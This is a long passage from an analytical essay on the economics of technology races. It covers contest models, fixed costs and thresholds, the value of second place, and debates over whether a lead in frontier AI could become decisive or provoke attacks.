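The effect is much stronger if each stage is an all-pay auction. In *Multi-battle contests*, Konrad and Kovenock (2009) found that if both sides value the prize equally and there is no other reward, the laggard gives up after a single loss and the leader wins every remaining stage without effort. Drawing level would be worth nothing to the laggard, since equals in an all-pay auction expect no gain.

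A laggard has a better chance of catching up when each stage carries a small prize of its own. In research, this might be a by-product the firm can sell or knowledge that cuts its costs elsewhere. Suppose the main prize is 100 and each stage is worth another 10. In Konrad and Kovenock's model, a laggard two or more wins behind wins the next stage half the time, because the main prize isn't at stake in that stage and both sides compete only for the 10. When the laggard is only one win behind, the leader fights hard to stay ahead, and the laggard's chance of winning the next stage falls to 4.5%.

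Konrad and Kovenock conclude that even a large lead doesn't fully discourage the other side, and that a distant laggard can recover. Its effort can recover, but its chance of winning the main prize may stay tiny. With these numbers, a laggard that has lost the first two stages of a race to three wins has about a 1% chance of the main prize. Even if each stage were worth 100, its chance would be only 6%. So a laggard may keep spending just because the milestones are worth having.

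Counting milestones can also mislead about who is in trouble. Suppose there are no intermediate prizes, and one competitor values winning at 100 and needs three more wins, while its rival values winning at 50 and needs two. By Konrad and Kovenock's formulas, the trailing competitor wins the next stage 75% of the time and has an expected payoff of 50, while its rival's expected payoff is zero. The trailing competitor should give up only if it needs five wins to its rival's two.

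How long discouragement lasts depends on whether early wins keep their value. Deng and colleagues show that discouragement persists in any contest where only the number of wins matters, not their order. In a tug-of-war, where the winner must get a certain number of wins ahead, a laggard stops trying once the lead is large enough, however far away the finish is. If victory instead requires a long run of consecutive wins, one loss wipes out the leader's run, and both sides keep competing. A random event that sends everyone back to the start has a similar effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that leadership can keep changing hands in competition over emerging technologies. A given lead is therefore less discouraging when a new method could make the technology obsolete than when the technology is settled.

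### When the laggard works harder

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reached a different result, partly prompted by studies in which real firms tried harder after falling behind. In his model, a firm's hazard rate is

λ × current effort + γ × knowledge^ψ,

where knowledge is what remains of the firm's past research after some of it has gone out of date. The numbers λ and γ set how much current effort and knowledge contribute. If γ is zero, the race is memoryless. The exponent ψ determines whether additional knowledge brings diminishing returns (below 1), constant returns (1) or increasing returns (above 1).

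In this model, the leader's knowledge from past work still gives it a chance of a discovery if it spends less, so it cuts its spending, and the laggard has more reason to spend. Doraszelski could not solve the model with algebra, so he computed the equilibrium for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, half with constant and half with increasing returns. Under constant returns, the laggard always spent more than the leader and the gap in knowledge always narrowed, excluding a few per cent of cases with numerical problems. He found the same pattern in an example with diminishing returns.

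With increasing returns, the laggard may spend less than the leader early on and more later, once it has built up enough knowledge. It outspent the leader at every point in only 13% of those cases. The gap still narrowed at every point in 68% of them, because the leader's larger stock of knowledge loses more to obsolescence.

Working harder doesn't make the laggard the favourite. In one example with constant returns, the leader starts with one and a half times the level of knowledge at which both firms would eventually settle, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard outspends the leader throughout and still wins only about 28% of the time. Doraszelski points out that this is why the leader can relax.

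The conclusion depends on adding knowledge and current effort together, which lets a firm with enough knowledge make the discovery without any current effort. If knowledge only helps a firm that is also working, the leader has more reason to keep spending, and Doraszelski expects the pattern to shift back toward the leader pulling away. The model also can't show when a laggard should quit, because it has no fixed cost and the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, so some effort is always worthwhile.

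### Questions for judging a real race

An observer can learn a good deal about which model fits a race from the following questions.

- **Do newcomers do as well as established competitors on the same annual budget?** If they do, the race is close to memoryless, and a rival's past spending should not deter anyone. If they do worse, the size of the difference shows how much a lead is worth.
- **Could both competitors cover their remaining costs if neither ever quit?** A laggard that could do so has no reason to leave just because it is behind. If only one could, the laggard needs a realistic way of becoming the favourite.
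- **Has the order changed before?** Past changes of leader at new stages or with new methods suggest that leapfrogging is possible. A laggard that only follows the leader's method has a weaker claim to this evidence than one with an approach of its own.
- **How long does it take rivals to learn of each other's progress?** The useful comparison is with the time a laggard would need to draw level in a sprint. If the leader would find out within weeks and the sprint would take a year, secrecy won't help much.
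- **What happens to a leader's results when it cuts its research budget?** If discoveries keep coming from old work, Doraszelski's model is a better guide, and the laggard may do well to outspend the leader. If they soon stop, the leader will probably keep spending more.
- **Can the laggard run a smaller programme?** If half the budget buys well over half the rate of progress, a reduced effort may pay where a full one would not. If a half-sized programme achieves almost nothing, the choice is close to yes or no.
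- **What would the laggard gain from its next milestone if it never won the race?** Sales or useful knowledge can justify reaching the milestone, but the laggard should not count them as evidence that it will win.
- **Is there a date after which winning is worth much less?** If so, the laggard should decide in advance which milestone it must reach by when, and stop if it misses it.

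## Looking for thresholds and fixed costs

In most of the examples so far, a laggard's first units of effort did some good. In some projects, though, effort does no good until it passes a threshold. Half a bridge, for example, carries no traffic. A threshold is the strongest argument for an all-or-nothing choice, because it can make a small investment worse than either quitting or spending a lot. But the larger investment only has to be enough to pass the threshold, which may be far less than everything a competitor has.

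### Fixed costs of entry

A fixed cost is one that a competitor must pay before any of its other spending counts, such as the cost of a laboratory. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a rival that always spends 50, the best effort was 21, for a payoff of 8.6. A fixed cost of 5 reduces the payoff to 3.6 but leaves the best effort at 21, because it doesn't change what the next unit of spending adds. With a fixed cost of 10, the competitor should quit. No fixed cost makes going all in the best choice in this example.

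A competitor that has already built its laboratory should ignore the cost of building it when deciding whether to stay in the race. Staying may therefore make sense even if a newcomer would be wrong to join. If the equipment becomes obsolete every two years, though, staying means paying the fixed cost again, and the competitor has to decide each time whether to do so.

### Known and unknown thresholds

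Suppose a competitor wins 100 if it spends at least 40 and nothing otherwise, whatever anyone else does. It should spend exactly 40, for a net gain of 60, whether its budget is 50 or 5,000. If it spent 39, it would lose all 39, and anything it spent above 40 would be wasted. A competitor with a budget of 30 should quit. If the threshold is 120, everyone should quit, because reaching it costs more than the 100 they would win.

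In research, nobody usually knows the threshold beforehand. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 40, so that each further unit of effort has about a one-in-forty chance of reaching the threshold if the earlier ones haven't. Effort x then succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x/40). The first unit adds 2.5 to the expected winnings, and the value of another unit falls to its cost of 1 at

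x = 40 × ln 2.5 ≈ 37.

The competitor succeeds 60% of the time and nets 23 on average. Any particular threshold would produce a sharp jump, but uncertainty about where it lies smooths the jump into a curve with diminishing returns, and partial investment is again the best choice.

The answer depends on what the competitor knows about small efforts. If it is sure that no effort below 30 can work, and the extra effort needed beyond 30 is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10, the average threshold is still 40. But the competitor should now spend 53, which succeeds 90% of the time, and an effort of 20 would have no chance of success.

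These answers also assume that the competitor must choose the size of the project in advance. Suppose instead that it can spend one unit at a time and stop as soon as it succeeds. In the first exponential example, the next unit is worth 2.5 however many have failed, so the competitor should continue until it succeeds or runs out of money. With a budget of 100, it succeeds 92% of the time, the same as if it had committed the full amount at the start, but it spends only 37 on average.

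### When returns rise until a competitor draws level

A rival's effort can act as a threshold too. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that military forces gain enormously when they go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. In a Tullock contest, returns start to diminish before the two sides are level. At r = 2, for example, they do so once a competitor spends about 58% as much as its rival. Hirshleifer proposed a contest success function that depends on the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio. A competitor that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability

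1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))).

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest where the efforts are equal. The number k, which sets its slope, plays the part that r plays in a Tullock contest. With k = 0.1, a prize of 100 and a rival that spends 40, the results are these:

| Effort | Chance of winning | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5% | −5 |
| 20 | 12% | −8 |
| 30 | 27% | −3 |
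| 40 | 50% | 10 |
| 50 | 73% | 23 |
| 61 | 89% | 28 |
| 80 | 98% | 18 |
| 100 | 99.8% | −0.2 |

The best amount to spend is about 61. Spending less than about 34 is no better than spending nothing, and spending 100 is worse than quitting. A competitor should spend its whole budget only if that budget is between about 34 and 61, because its money then runs out while another unit is still worth more than it costs. With a smaller budget it should quit, and with a larger one it should stop at about 61.

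As the rival spends more, the competitor should match each extra unit and stay about 21 ahead. Once the rival passes about 68, the competitor should drop straight to zero. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, calls this point the close-out bid. A small increase in the rival's budget can therefore change the competitor's best choice from spending nearly 90 to spending nothing.

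A curve of this shape justifies a large effort only if it is steep enough. At the steepest point, a unit of effort adds k/4 to the chance of winning, and in this example that increase is worth 2.5. If k were 0.04 or less, no unit of effort would be worth more than it cost, and both sides should spend nothing, an outcome Hirshleifer calls "peace."

He also found that one side may rationally spend nothing. In his example, k is 0.04 and the two sides value the prize at 400 and 100. The stronger side spends 66 and the weaker side spends nothing, which leaves the weaker side with a 7% chance of winning and a payoff of 6.7. In a Tullock contest, a side that spends nothing has no chance of winning if its rival spends anything. Hirshleifer thought the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information or a winner too exhausted to collect all the spoils. In a technology race, a competitor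 that quits might keep some chance of winning if it already has a usable product or if its rival may fail.

Two competitors that value the prize differently can't both settle on steady effort in this contest if each pays a constant price per unit. One more unit always raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount, so it can't be worth exactly its cost to both. Suppose k = 0.1 and the sides value the prize at 100 and 50. By Ewerhart's formulas, the leader spends 21, while the laggard spends nothing 96% of the time and 31 otherwise. Ewerhart calls this pattern insurgency. A laggard that valued the prize at 49 would always spend nothing, whereas in a Tullock contest with r = 1 it would steadily spend about 11. Hirshleifer notes that both sides may again invest steadily if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

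The pressure to stay out grows with the number of competitors. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun found that at most one competitor is active unless the contest is quite decisive. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) reports that in very decisive contests, each competitor either always stays out or sometimes spends close to the second-highest value that any competitor puts on the prize. Even among identical competitors, some can stay out while others compete.

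The difference form bases the chance of winning only on the absolute gap in spending, which is a problem when research budgets vary widely in scale. Spending 1,061 against 1,040 gives the same 89% chance as spending 61 against 40, which is hard to believe for two laboratories. If budgets grow several times over during a race, an estimate of k from the early years will probably exaggerate how much a given gap matters later.

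### A small stake as an option

A small investment can be worth making even when it can't win anything, because it may reveal whether a large one would. Suppose the threshold is either 40 or 120, with equal odds. A competitor that commits 40 blind nets 10 on average, since it has an even chance at 100. If it first pays 5 to find out which threshold is the real one, it spends the 40 only when that will work, and nets

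½ × (100 − 40) − 5 = 25.

The information is worth up to 20. Paying 5 for it makes sense if the chance of the low threshold is above one in twelve (about 8%), whereas committing 40 without it requires a chance above 40%.

A pilot project may give the wrong answer, however. If this one is right 80% of the time, the competitor nets 15, and if it is right less than 70% of the time, committing without a pilot is better. In AI, some innovations bring larger savings as training runs grow, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small test could make such a method look worse than it is.

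Economists call the right to invest later, without any obligation to do so, a real option. The theory applies when the future is uncertain and investors can't recover what they spend. Investing uses up the option to wait, so a project should be worth more than it costs before anyone invests in it. Hsu and Lambrecht's *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information* gives the rule for a firm with no rivals. With an interest rate of 5%, no expected growth and annual volatility of 20%, the firm should wait until the project is worth about 1.9 times its cost.

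A rival can destroy most of that advantage. In Hsu and Lambrecht's model, an established firm doesn't know how much a challenger would have to pay for a competing patent. If the challenger has any chance of getting the patent first, the established firm invests as soon as investing is no worse than losing the patent. But a race can also make firms wait. Leung and Kwok, in *Real options game models of R&D competition between asymmetric firms with spillovers*, describe a model by Weeds in which two firms may both hold back because neither wants to start a costly race. In their own model, firms never invest early to preempt each other if each firm's research also speeds up the other's.

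A quick test can be worth running even under a good deal of this pressure. In the example with two possible thresholds, suppose a rival may take the prize during the test, and the competitor would find out before spending the 40. Testing is still better than committing blind if the chance of losing the prize this way is below one half. So "we can't afford to wait" justifies committing early only if the competitor is likely to lose more from the delay than the information is worth.

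### Pooling effort

Laggards that can't reach a threshold separately may reach it together. Suppose three of them have budgets of 25 each and face the rival that spends 40 in the logistic example. Alone, each would do best to spend nothing. If they pool their money and agree to split the prize, each should contribute about 20 and would net about 9.

Pooling can also make a project worthwhile when it is too expensive for any one partner. With a threshold of 120, two partners that could each get 100 from the technology should pay 60 each, for a net gain of 40 each. This works only if one partner's use of the technology doesn't reduce its value to the other. If they had to share a single prize of 100, they would still lose 20 together.

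The partners are in a stag hunt, so each should pay only if it trusts the other to pay too. A promise to return the money if the total falls short removes most of the risk. If the threshold were 40, the problem would be different, because either partner would pay the whole amount if it had to, but each would prefer that the other pay.

### A minimum scale for frontier AI

One threshold claim about AI is that a developer needs a minimum scale to compete at the frontier, meaning with the most capable models. If so, the chance of winning should stay close to zero until a developer can afford a frontier training run, and then rise steeply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of such a run at about $500 million and projects a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

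The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that experiments took the rest. A laggard might need fewer experiments if it learns from the leaders, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared companies' spending and found the evidence inconclusive.

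High costs don't establish a threshold, though, because performance could still rise gradually with spending. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this relationship on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ten times as much training computation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. By that estimate, if one developer's model scores 50%, a rival's model with a tenth of the computation would score about 31%. That is a large disadvantage, but on this curve even the first several hundred million dollars of spending improve the score.

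Mertens and colleagues also found that computation explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, so a developer with much less of it will probably stay behind there. Epoch AI similarly thinks that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can shrink the gap severalfold by training on the leaders' outputs, but probably can't close it. Open models have followed the frontier at a roughly constant distance. A hard threshold would have kept these laboratories from producing anything competitive. Still, a gradual rise in capability can produce a jump in payoff if customers or armies want only the best model. A minimum-scale claim made on those grounds is about the payoff, so exam scores can't settle it.

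The entry price also depends on whether a competitor wants a particular capability or a permanent place at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a slower rate for algorithmic progress alone, with the computation needed for a given performance halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that costs $500 million today would cost about $180 million in a year and $60 million in two, even without cheaper hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

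The cost of reaching the frontier, by contrast, is rising. Epoch AI finds that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take a $500 million run to about $6 billion in two years. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that keeping pace requires know-how that money alone doesn't buy. So a laggard that wants to stay at the frontier must pay a fixed cost again with each generation, several times larger each time, while one that can wait for a given capability faces a falling threshold. Frontier costs may not keep rising this fast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the gap in computation could shrink if revenue from ever-larger models stops growing fast enough to pay for them.

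### Self-improvement and permanent leads

The other claim is that once AI can improve itself, whoever is ahead will stay ahead. Here the threshold is a level of capability rather than spending. Beyond it, the rate of progress should rise with capability, so even a small lead turns into a large one.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this acceleration would sustain itself without more staff or computing power. The condition depends on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a given capability needs. A 1% gain in efficiency has to raise the rate of further improvements by more than 1%, including the effect of better AI helping researchers. If it raises the rate by less, progress slows unless more staff or computing power make up the difference. Fully automating AI research therefore isn't enough by itself, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI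 gets better at finding them.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI was to this condition, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, which is a gain of about 9% a point. To meet the condition, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive over the same rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing, and they don't rule out AI crossing the threshold soon.

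Crossing a threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. If AI speeds up some parts of research and not others, the slow parts eventually limit overall progress. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency can at most double its speed. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also end the speedup.

Research spending can have diminishing returns even while progress keeps accelerating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a takeoff in which AI speeds up its own development, but quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace. A developer that used half as much computing power would still move at 71% of the speed, so partial investment can remain sensible during a takeoff.

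The same model shows how a small lead could come to look permanent. Its capability scale runs from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A laggard that followed the same path three months later would start 4% of the scale behind and be half the scale behind when the leader reached the top, but it would reach the top itself after another three months.

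The lead is permanent only if the laggard also falls further behind in time, or if the leader uses its three months to stop the laggard from finishing. Epoch AI considers the first possibility realistic, because the companies with the most computing power can run more AI researchers. They could also keep their best models to themselves, leaving laggards less to learn from. The second possibility depends on what the leader could do to its rivals with a brief but very large advantage.

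## Working out what second place is worth

In most of the examples so far, the loser got nothing. In practice, the loser of a technology race may still sell a product, copy the winner's, or use what it learned. The value of second place affects how hard a competitor should try and can determine whether it should take part at all.

### Effort and the loser's prize

Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, analyze a contest in which the loser also gets a prize. Suppose two equal competitors face each other at r = 1, the winner gets W and the loser gets L. In equilibrium each spends

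(W − L)/4

and expects to net L + (W − L)/4. With a first prize of 100, adding a second prize of 40 cuts each side's effort from 25 to 15 and raises its payoff from 25 to 55. Of the extra 30, 20 comes from the even chance of getting the second prize and 10 from spending less.

Effort depends only on the gap between the prizes, so each side spends 25 whether the prizes are 140 and 40 or 100 and 0. The loser's prize can also be negative. Suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100, perhaps because the winner can now dictate to it. Each side then spends 50 and expects a payoff of −50. Both would do better to spend nothing and toss a coin, for an average payoff of 0. But a competitor that quits alone is sure to lose 100, so both keep spending.

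Whether to take part also depends on what someone who never raced would get. Suppose using the winner's technology is worth 40 but requires an investment of 10 in trained staff and equipment. Economists call the ability to use other people's discoveries absorptive capacity. The investment is worthwhile even for a competitor with no chance of winning, because it nets 30.

If the stake also counts as effort in the race, the competitor may win as well. Against the rival from the first example, which always spends 50, and with a first prize of 100, the results are these:

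| What the loser gets | Best effort | Payoff | Payoff from quitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 40, if it spent at least 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 40, even if it never raced | 4.8 | 40.5 | 40 |

In the second row, the competitor spends half as much as in the first but would lose far more by quitting. In the third row, it gains only 0.5 by racing, and a small fixed cost would make watching and copying the better choice.

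With three or more competitors, a second prize can increase effort. Szymanski and Valletti (2004), in *Incentive effects of second prizes*, found that this can happen when one of three contestants is very strong, because the other two then have a prize they can realistically win. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) cites a stronger result, that equal prizes for everyone except last place draw the most effort from identical competitors whose costs rise faster than their effort. The value of second place has a clear effect on effort in a two-way race, but in a larger race the effect depends on who is competing for it.

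### Imitation and the advantage of going second

Some of the loser's prize may come directly from the winner's spending. In another version of Chowdhury and Sheremeta's model, the loser gets a benefit proportional to the winner's effort. With a first prize of 100 and a benefit equal to the winner's full effort, each side's effort falls from 25 to 20 and its payoff rises from 25 to 40. If the winner benefits just as much from the loser's effort, each side's effort returns to 25. So leaked research weakens a race when the loser gains more from it than the winner does, but not when both gain equally.

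If copying is cheap enough, a firm may prefer to let its rival go first. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, model two identical firms that can each introduce a product in a market of uncertain size. The first to enter pays to innovate and earns a monopoly profit until the second pays to imitate it and enters too. When imitation is expensive, the firms race to enter first. When it is cheap, they fight a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to innovate.

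Suppose two firms in the market would each earn half of what a single firm would. With an interest rate of 5%, no expected growth and annual volatility of 20%, their formulas place the dividing line where imitation costs about 74% as much as innovation. At a volatility of 40%, the line rises to about 79%, because waiting is more valuable in a less predictable market.

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues compare medicines with vaccines. A generic manufacturer can copy most medicines cheaply unless a patent prevents it. Vaccines are harder to copy because a rival can't work out important production details from the finished product and must also run its own clinical trials. Some parts of AI are easy to copy and others are hard. Chinese laboratories have trained models on the outputs of American models, but nobody can reproduce an advanced chip factory from the chips it makes.

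### The argument that the winner takes everything

All of this assumes that the winner leaves the loser free to copy, sell and try again. Many people who favour racing to build very powerful AI doubt this. They expect whoever succeeds first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a technological and other advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination."

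*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and then criticizes an argument much like Aschenbrenner's. In this argument, AGI would automate research and other work, giving the country that controlled it economic and technological superiority, which the country would then turn into military superiority. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), proponents also rely on the claim that beyond some point the leader could keep or widen its lead indefinitely. The paper quotes Amodei's suggestion that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage.

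The advantage could come from familiar kinds of weapons. Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness* that the coalition in the Gulf War lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth technology. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison works for China only if AI can also defeat a nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI might do this, either by finding and destroying an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or by making a leak-proof missile defence possible. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

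A country might also become dominant without fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes an economy in which AI and robots produce more AI and robots, so that its growth rate rises with its size. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world with 40%, and they don't trade or share technology. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, their shares would never change. In Forethought's model, the larger bloc has 99% of world output by the time the smaller one has tripled its output.

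The bloc must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The argument is weakest in assuming that the technology stays in the leading country. To make the most money from AGI, American companies would have AI systems instruct workers in, say, German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow everyone else only through a large, coordinated effort to keep the technology from spreading this way.

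*Decisive Economic Advantage* describes simulations of a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40% to 60% of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Nearly all of these runs involved AI speeding up its own progress, but in 82 the leader pulled away just by reinvesting its income in computing power. A runaway lead therefore doesn't require exotic assumptions, but the percentages aren't the odds of domination, because nobody knows which combinations are realistic. The model also leaves out military power and alliances.

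Some formal models assume that second place is worthless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, sets the second mover's payoff at about zero, citing Bostrom. Conclusions about racing drawn from such models are only as reliable as that assumption.

### How long a lead would last

Suppose being ahead is worth 100 a year for as long as the lead lasts, and future payoffs are discounted at 5% a year. A permanent lead is then worth 2,000, a ten-year lead about 787 and a one-year lead about 98. People who agree completely about what AI will be able to do can therefore differ twentyfold in their estimates of the prize spread if they disagree about how long a lead will last.

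Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Proponents of racing seem to assume that at some point a one-level lead would be enough to defeat any rival, but domination might require level 30 against a rival's level 15. A rival could also prevent such a gap. It could steal the leader's model, since AI companies' security is generally rated 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, and only security rated 5 would stop a determined state. It could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

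They illustrate their argument with payoffs for two countries. In the version that favours racing, a country gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if neither races. Their doubts about a decisive advantage lead them to lower the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With their numbers, it is no longer strictly dominant but is still weakly dominant. A country does equally well by racing or holding back if the other side holds back, but if the other side races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. To remove the incentive to race, they would have to show that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. They do think racing carries serious dangers, which could lower its payoff enough.

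Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed others that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson also see few of the network effects that let a leading product keep its customers just because everyone else uses it. They acknowledge decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make advanced chips. Those leads depend on enormous investment and manufacturing know-how, while AI knowledge spreads through papers, product access and people who change jobs.

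In recent reporting by Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University also calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile."

Supporters of racing can answer that imitation may not keep up if AI takes over the research, a point one reader made in a comment on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. People would still leak, spy and change jobs at the usual speed even if the leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal. A four-month delay in copying would then leave the laggard 33 years of ordinary progress behind, a wider gap than the one in the Gulf War. At ten times the normal rate, the same delay would leave it a little over three years behind. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent such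 runaway progress, and think laggards would catch up once their own AI began improving itself.

But even if they do catch up, the leader has some time alone at the front. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what it would do with that time. He supposes that the United States builds AGI a year before China, which then starts an emergency programme of its own. The United States could use its AI to hack Chinese laboratories, seek international approval for air strikes, or share the technology to buy China off. It could also just enjoy a year of very fast growth before China catches up. He thinks people who want to race should say which they would choose and why a government would go through with it.

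The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted four years, is a precedent. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. Gwern thinks this plan could have preserved American supremacy, at least in theory, but was never going to happen. If a winner would act with similar restraint, the real prize is closer to the one-year figure of 98 than to the permanent figure of 2,000.

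Supporters of racing don't need to be certain that a lead would last, though. If there is a 10% chance that a one-year lead becomes permanent, its expected value rises from 98 to about 288. They also don't need to predict world domination. In a 2026 essay on AI leadership, Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and that authoritarian governments would use it for repression and military advantage. On that view, second place is bad, but it can still be worth something between winning and total loss, so partial investment could be rational.

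### A worthless second place as a reason to attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a nuclear-armed rival that believed this too would see a project to build it as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project was finished.

A rival's incentive to attack the leader depends on how much second place is worth. Suppose the rival values the present situation at 100, and an attack would stop the leader half the time but do the rival 40 in harm. If second place is worth 40, the attack gains an expected 30, which is less than the harm, so the rival should hold back. If second place is worth nothing, the expected gain is 50, and attacking is worthwhile. If losing is as bad as −100, the expected gain is 100. So the more completely the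 winner would dominate, the more likely rivals are to try to stop it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the leader's rivals will keep up by stealing the technology if they can, and may use force if they can't. The leader could avoid both outcomes only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought they might win themselves. Rivals who didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, which removes the usual reason to race against them. Secrecy would be difficult because a project of this size needs visible data centres, chips and electricity. And rivals who think they might win must be close behind, so the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

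Katzke and Futerman think a rival would want to avoid nuclear war but might still gamble on a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike. They cite a war game about advanced AI in which the players who were behind regularly turned to military force, though a game can't show how often real governments would do so. If they are right, supporters of racing can't count on American nuclear weapons to deter every attack. Better security could make sabotage harder, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this might leave a rival with missiles as its only option.

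The risk of attack depends more on what the rival believes second place is worth than on what it is actually worth. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are hard to count and that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a state quick to act in a crisis. The leader in a race may therefore provoke an attack by publicly saying that the winner will take everything, even if the claim is false. It can reduce the danger by making second place worth more, for example by credibly promising to share the technology.

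### Evidence that losing is tolerable or intolerable

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. The answers are at least partly measurable.

The value of second place depends partly on whether rivals can copy an advance before the leader can make its advantage permanent. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests examining each proposed route to domination separately, including what materials it requires and how long someone would have to control the AI. A cyberweapon requires only a computer, whereas a new missile defence requires factories and years of construction. If rivals copy advances within six months and every plausible route takes three years, coming second is probably tolerable, but it may not be if one route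 takes a few weeks.

The four-month gap between o1 and R1 may not be a good guide to future copying times, because people still did most AI research then. Losing would look more dangerous if copying still took four months once progress had accelerated, or if leaders stopped selling access to their best models.

Governments could also test how much a lead matters. In a cyber exercise, for example, the defenders could use models a year older than the attackers'. If they held out about as well as defenders with the newest models, a one-year lead would probably not be decisive in that field. If they lost nearly every time, the case for a large prize spread would be much stronger. For a nuclear power, the most alarming evidence would be that an enemy could reliably track its submarines and mobile launchers at once. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't networked, which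 makes them harder to disable by hacking.

In economic competition, the cause of a widening gap matters as much as its size. *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates a follower that tries to slow the leader's progress and limit its ability to expand. When the leader was pulling ahead through investment, these efforts prevented a decisive outcome in over 90% of cases, even if the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own. When AI was speeding up its own progress, they worked in only 12%. If investment is causing the gap, a follower can wait for better evidence, but if AI is speeding up its own progress, the follower may have to act before it knows how bad losing would be.

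## Counting the danger that speed creates for everyone

In most of the contests above, the worst harm a competitor could do to itself was to waste money. Some technologies can also hurt everyone, including whoever builds them. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. That would have killed both Germans and Americans, whichever side had built the bomb. A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that one competitor's speed creates and all competitors bear, and it changes what a competitor gains by going faster.

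### When the size of the prize cancels out

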